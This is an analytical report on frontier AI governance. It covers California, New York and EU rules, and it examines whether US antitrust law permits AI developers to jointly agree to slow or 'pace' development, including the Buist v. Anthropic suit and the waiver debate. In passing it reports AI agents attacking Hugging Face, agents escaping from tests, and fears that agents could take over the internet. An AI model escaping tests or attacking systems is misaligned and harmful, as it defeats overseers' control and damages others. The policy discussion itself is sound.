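The legal document has one advantage over the voluntary Preparedness Framework, which is that it contains no exception for careless rivals. Under the legal document, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable until it has added enough safeguards. OpenAI would still have to meet this standard even if it used the exception in its Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and it can revise the document and publish the change up to 30 days later.

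The law is also narrow and its fines are small. It concerns single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face probably falls far below this level. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Investigators' access to evidence and the embarrassment of a public case may deter developers more than the fine.

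New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A joint pledge that adopted the shortest of these reporting periods would give its signatories one rule to follow everywhere, and would add almost no burden for those who already operate in New York.

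### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice published the month before. Signatories pledge to follow the code, which sets out one way to meet those duties in more detail than the Act does.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which should reduce their paperwork and make it clearer what regulators expect. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

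The EU's voluntary code of practice, backed by the AI Act, handles refusal and withdrawal better than any of the American pledges. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up a convenient way of proving compliance but kept all its legal duties, so it was no freer than its competitors to be careless. A company that signed and then left would be in the same position. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, which is enough to change a decision about a release.

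The code also makes companies plan for their own failures to follow it. OpenAI says in its governance framework that if it finds such a failure, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct it. Drafters of an American pledge could copy that duty and add a deadline and an outside check.

But the code gets its strength from the Act, so companies can't reproduce it in a pledge with no such law behind it. Even in Europe, the Commission gained the power to impose fines only recently, and did not yet have it at the time of the Grok scandal in January 2026.

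### Whether law strengthens pledges or pledges delay law

California's experience gives some support to the view that a pledge can prepare the way for law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, and set up a working group instead. A year later he signed SB 53, whose central duty is to publish a safety framework, much like what companies had promised in Seoul. Many of the largest developers already had one by then, which made the law easier for them to accept.

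A critic could read the same events as a warning. California rejected the more demanding bill and settled for something companies had already volunteered to do. The law added a duty to follow the framework but left companies to decide how strict that framework should be. The Seoul pledge may have both helped the law pass and limited what it required, but one case is not enough to tell the two effects apart.

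A federal law was unlikely even without the Accord. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said earlier proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by new technology. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was only a start. Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, and a greater danger may be that the Accord becomes an argument for trying again. Signatories could rule this out by promising not to use the pledge as a reason to oppose or replace binding rules.

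Evidence that legal pressure improves companies' compliance is also mixed. OpenAI named its outside evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day California sued it. Agreements with four organisations take longer than a day to negotiate, so the suit itself can't have produced them. The state's investigation, open since September, may have sped them up, but so may Altman's earlier promise and the Accord.

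Anthropic, however, withdrew its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law required it to keep the pledge. A law that makes companies follow their own published rules can encourage them to publish weaker ones, although Anthropic cited competition, not the law, as its reason for withdrawing.

On this evidence, American law does more to hold companies to their written commitments than to make those commitments demanding. The pledge's drafters still have to secure demanding duties, but they can make them easier to enforce by requiring each signatory to copy them into its legally binding framework in California within 90 days of signing. If a company refused, the other signatories would see how seriously it took its promise before they had spent anything on compliance.

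## Agreeing on the pace of development within competition law

Even if a law makes a developer keep its promise, the developer may lose customers by doing so. Suppose three developers plan to release new models in March, and each would like two more months of testing. A developer that waits alone gives its rivals two months to win its customers. If all three agree to wait until May, none loses customers to the others by waiting. In the worked game, such an agreement would remove the competitive loss that makes cheating more tempting.

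An agreed delay deals with free riding more directly than any other duty in a joint pledge, although a member could still cheat by releasing early, and a fourth developer outside the agreement would gain from the three members' restraint. Because the delay works by stopping members from competing on release dates, it is also the duty most exposed to competition law. Customers get all three models two months later and can't switch to a faster supplier among them, and competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements with that effect.

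### The proposals to slow down

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer could be confident the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

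Dario Amodei made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which he also promised embedded evaluators. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

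By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
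2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step raises most of the legal difficulty. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, developers might agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software weaknesses by itself would have to pass certain safety checks before its developer could continue. They might also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support, and a footnote mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. But he didn't want companies to wait for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as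 saying they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

Amodei's essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an employee letter of the same name. Employees who sign for themselves don't commit their employers to anything, so such a letter carries much less legal risk than a joint pledge by the companies.

Other leaders endorsed only part of the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of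 Google DeepMind all endorsed "variations" of the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Musk's variation, in which companies would agree to withhold new models, might offer the worst trade-off between competition and safety. Customers would have less choice, which is what worries competition lawyers, but the models would still exist inside the companies, where agents have already escaped from tests.

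### How American law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Because Section 1 covers only agreements, a developer that delays a model on its own initiative doesn't violate it.

If there is an agreement, the court has to choose between two methods of judging it. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning automatically and regardless of the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts review most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two methods decisive for a pacing agreement.

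An agreement among AI developers to release fewer models, or to release them later, looks much like the textbook output restriction, in which oil companies agree to pump less. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits automatically. It made an exception because teams have to agree on some things before they can play each other, but the NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to use the same exception, since none of them needs a rival's consent to build a model.

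Even case-by-case review might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The case for pacing AI development also starts from the claim that competition makes the product unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

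The doctrine of ancillary restraints offers a better defence. It allows competitors to restrict themselves if the restriction is secondary to a lawful collaboration, reasonably necessary for it and proportionate. Suppose six developers build a shared test of whether a model can break into hospital networks, and agree not to train their models on the test questions. That restricts them, but the test would be useless without it. A further agreement not to release any model before September, whatever the results, would not meet the doctrine's conditions, because the test would work just as well without it.

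According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. The argument about output has some merit, since a disaster could shrink the whole industry, but the companies would have to persuade a court by forecasting something that has never happened. Clubic also notes that the defence becomes much weaker if the pause is the main purpose of the agreement.

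The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint work partial protection from antitrust law, though Congress didn't write it for agreements to slow development. Under the act, courts must review qualifying joint research and standards work case by case, and partners who notify the government can limit any damages to the actual harm.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission offers similar advisory opinions. These statements guide only the agencies' own enforcement, according to Mondaq, although a court might find them persuasive. State attorneys general and private customers could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. A federal investigation could also take years and require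 millions of pages of documents, even if it found nothing wrong.

### Three clauses and their legal risk

| Example clause | Legal risk | Reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signatory will send the others a technical report on every serious safety incident. | Low | Nobody promises to sell less or later. | Including release plans, costs or prices |
| Each signatory will run the same cyberattack test before releasing a model and publish the result. | Low to moderate | Each developer decides what to do about its result. | Writing a test that only the largest companies can afford |
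| No signatory will release a new flagship model before 1 September, or train one with more than a set amount of computing power. | High | Rivals agree directly on what they will supply and when. | Adding penalties, which would confirm that the promise is binding |

Some reports carry antitrust risk even when company names are removed. In 2023 the Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, a firm that collected data on prices, output and costs from meat processors, sometimes weekly, and sent it back to its clients in what the government called "loosely anonymized" form. The government challenged the exchange itself, without having to prove that the processors had fixed prices, and announced a proposed settlement in May 2026, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). By analogy, a pledge's central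 body could circulate anonymous accounts of escaped agents fairly safely, but shouldn't circulate anonymous training schedules.

A common test becomes riskier under competition law when a bad result has consequences for other companies. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger.

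If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme carries little legal risk but may achieve little. If the developers formally promise one another to pause, courts may automatically find the agreement illegal. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

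He also points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as clear commitments, notices to other members, outside verification and penalties for cheating, would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The more precise a pacing clause is, the harder it is to evade but the riskier it is in court.

The distinction between a test and a delay also affects more ordinary clauses. If signatories promise to give outside testers 30 days with every model, each company still chooses when that period begins, and the testers need the time. A promise to wait two months before every release is much harder to defend if there is no work to do during the wait.

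### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people a slowdown might have harmed.

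The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. Stan reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

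It isn't clear that these statements amount to an agreement. Altman endorsed a goal without naming a date or a limit, and Musk said research was unlikely to slow at all. The several weeks of work may have been about the proposed standards body, which would be easier to defend than a slowdown. OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, before Amodei published anything, which suggests it had its own reasons. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show what better model they would otherwise have received for their subscriptions.

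No court appears to have ruled on these questions by early December. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, still lists the suit as new.

Because of the suit, whatever its outcome, drafters who want a clause on pace should take it to the Justice Department before anyone announces it or praises a rival's version online. A joint pledge is public by definition, so a company can't later deny that it signed.

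### The carmakers who agreed not to do better

Companies can also collude on quality. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about $1 billion for their part in an agreement among carmakers not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. The carmakers' earlier work together on the cleaning technology was lawful. The agreement kept buyers from choosing a cleaner car and made air pollution worse.

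Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in Clubic that AI developers could face a similar accusation if they jointly agreed not to deploy safety measures. A pledge should therefore set minimums and leave every signatory free to exceed them. For example, "at least 30 days of outside testing" lets a developer offer 60 days and advertise the difference, while "30 days of outside testing" could become a limit that nobody exceeds. If a pledge lets signatories suspend a safeguard when a rival lacks it, each company should make that decision separately, because a joint decision to drop the safeguard would look a lot like the carmakers' agreement.

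The case is less helpful on whether developers may agree to slow down. A plaintiff could argue that the developers, like the carmakers, are agreeing not to improve their products. The developers would answer that the carmakers held back something that protected the public, whereas the developers are holding back something that endangers it. A court would have to decide whether a safer model that arrives later and can do less is a worse product, and subscribers and the rest of the public might well disagree about that.

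### The dispute over a waiver

Stan describes Amodei as wanting a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let developers discuss a limit with less fear of a lawsuit, while an exemption for the slowdown itself would let them enforce one.

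Felstead agrees with supporters that legal uncertainty alone deters useful cooperation. But he wants only a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it as a cover for collusion, rather than a general exemption for AI developers. Alford explains that developers are making the request because they don't want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed.

Several current and former officials think existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies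 have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

These officials and the companies are partly talking about different things. Existing law probably leaves room for sharing incident reports and building common tests, but that doesn't mean it allows a compute limit. Kanter responds that developers "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. Whether he is right depends on how much a developer loses by slowing down alone. Zuckerberg thinks the loss is small because customers will reward safety. If the loss is large, existing law protects the easier forms of cooperation but leaves the main cause of free riding in place.

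Critics see the waiver as a way to protect the leading developers. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

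In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to leaving the remedy to the industry, especially to a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection has force even if Amodei is sincere. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down equally keeps its lead, so a slowdown serves both its commercial interest and its safety goals, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two shaped the details of its proposal.

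Officials could address part of this criticism through the waiver's terms. They could write the pace limit themselves, attend every meeting, publish the minutes and let the waiver expire after a year. They could also exempt developers well behind the frontier, so that the limit wouldn't stop them from catching up. This exemption would make the leaders less willing to sign, so their response to it would help reveal their motives.

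On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which contains anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust specialists outside the dispute. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought that, under *Professional Engineers*, the agencies may not be allowed to trade competition for safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the specialists, so their answers are at best a rough guide to expert opinion.

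In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving a gap that new guidance could fill. They have since opened a joint public inquiry into a replacement, and by September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Neither agency appears to have issued any new guidance by early December. Whether they do may depend on politics, since Ferguson reportedly said that Trump would have the final word on any AI policy.

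### What drafters can do before the law changes

A drafter who can't wait for a waiver could tie delay to a test result instead of a date:

> Before releasing a model, each signatory will have an outside assessor run the common test. If the model fails, the signatory will not release it until the assessor confirms a fix. Each signatory decides alone when to train a model, when to submit it for testing and when to release a model that has passed. Signatories will not tell one another their release plans, computing budgets or prices.

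This clause still restricts output, so a lawyer should review it, and the developers should preferably get a business-review letter. But the restriction is there to support a test, and the developers make no agreement about how fast to develop their models. The assessor should also be willing to test any developer's model on the same terms, so that the members don't appear to be shutting out competitors.

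The clause protects less against free riding than an agreed date would. A developer whose model fails the test in March has to stop while rivals whose models passed keep selling, so it still loses customers. Some of that pressure is useful because it encourages developers to build models that pass. But it also encourages them to lobby for an easier test, and an assessor that depends on their fees has a reason to agree.

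Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself. As Felstead points out, if a law required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, complying with it plainly wouldn't be a conspiracy. The law would also bind American developers that had refused to sign a pledge. By November Amodei had moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with pacing and "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.
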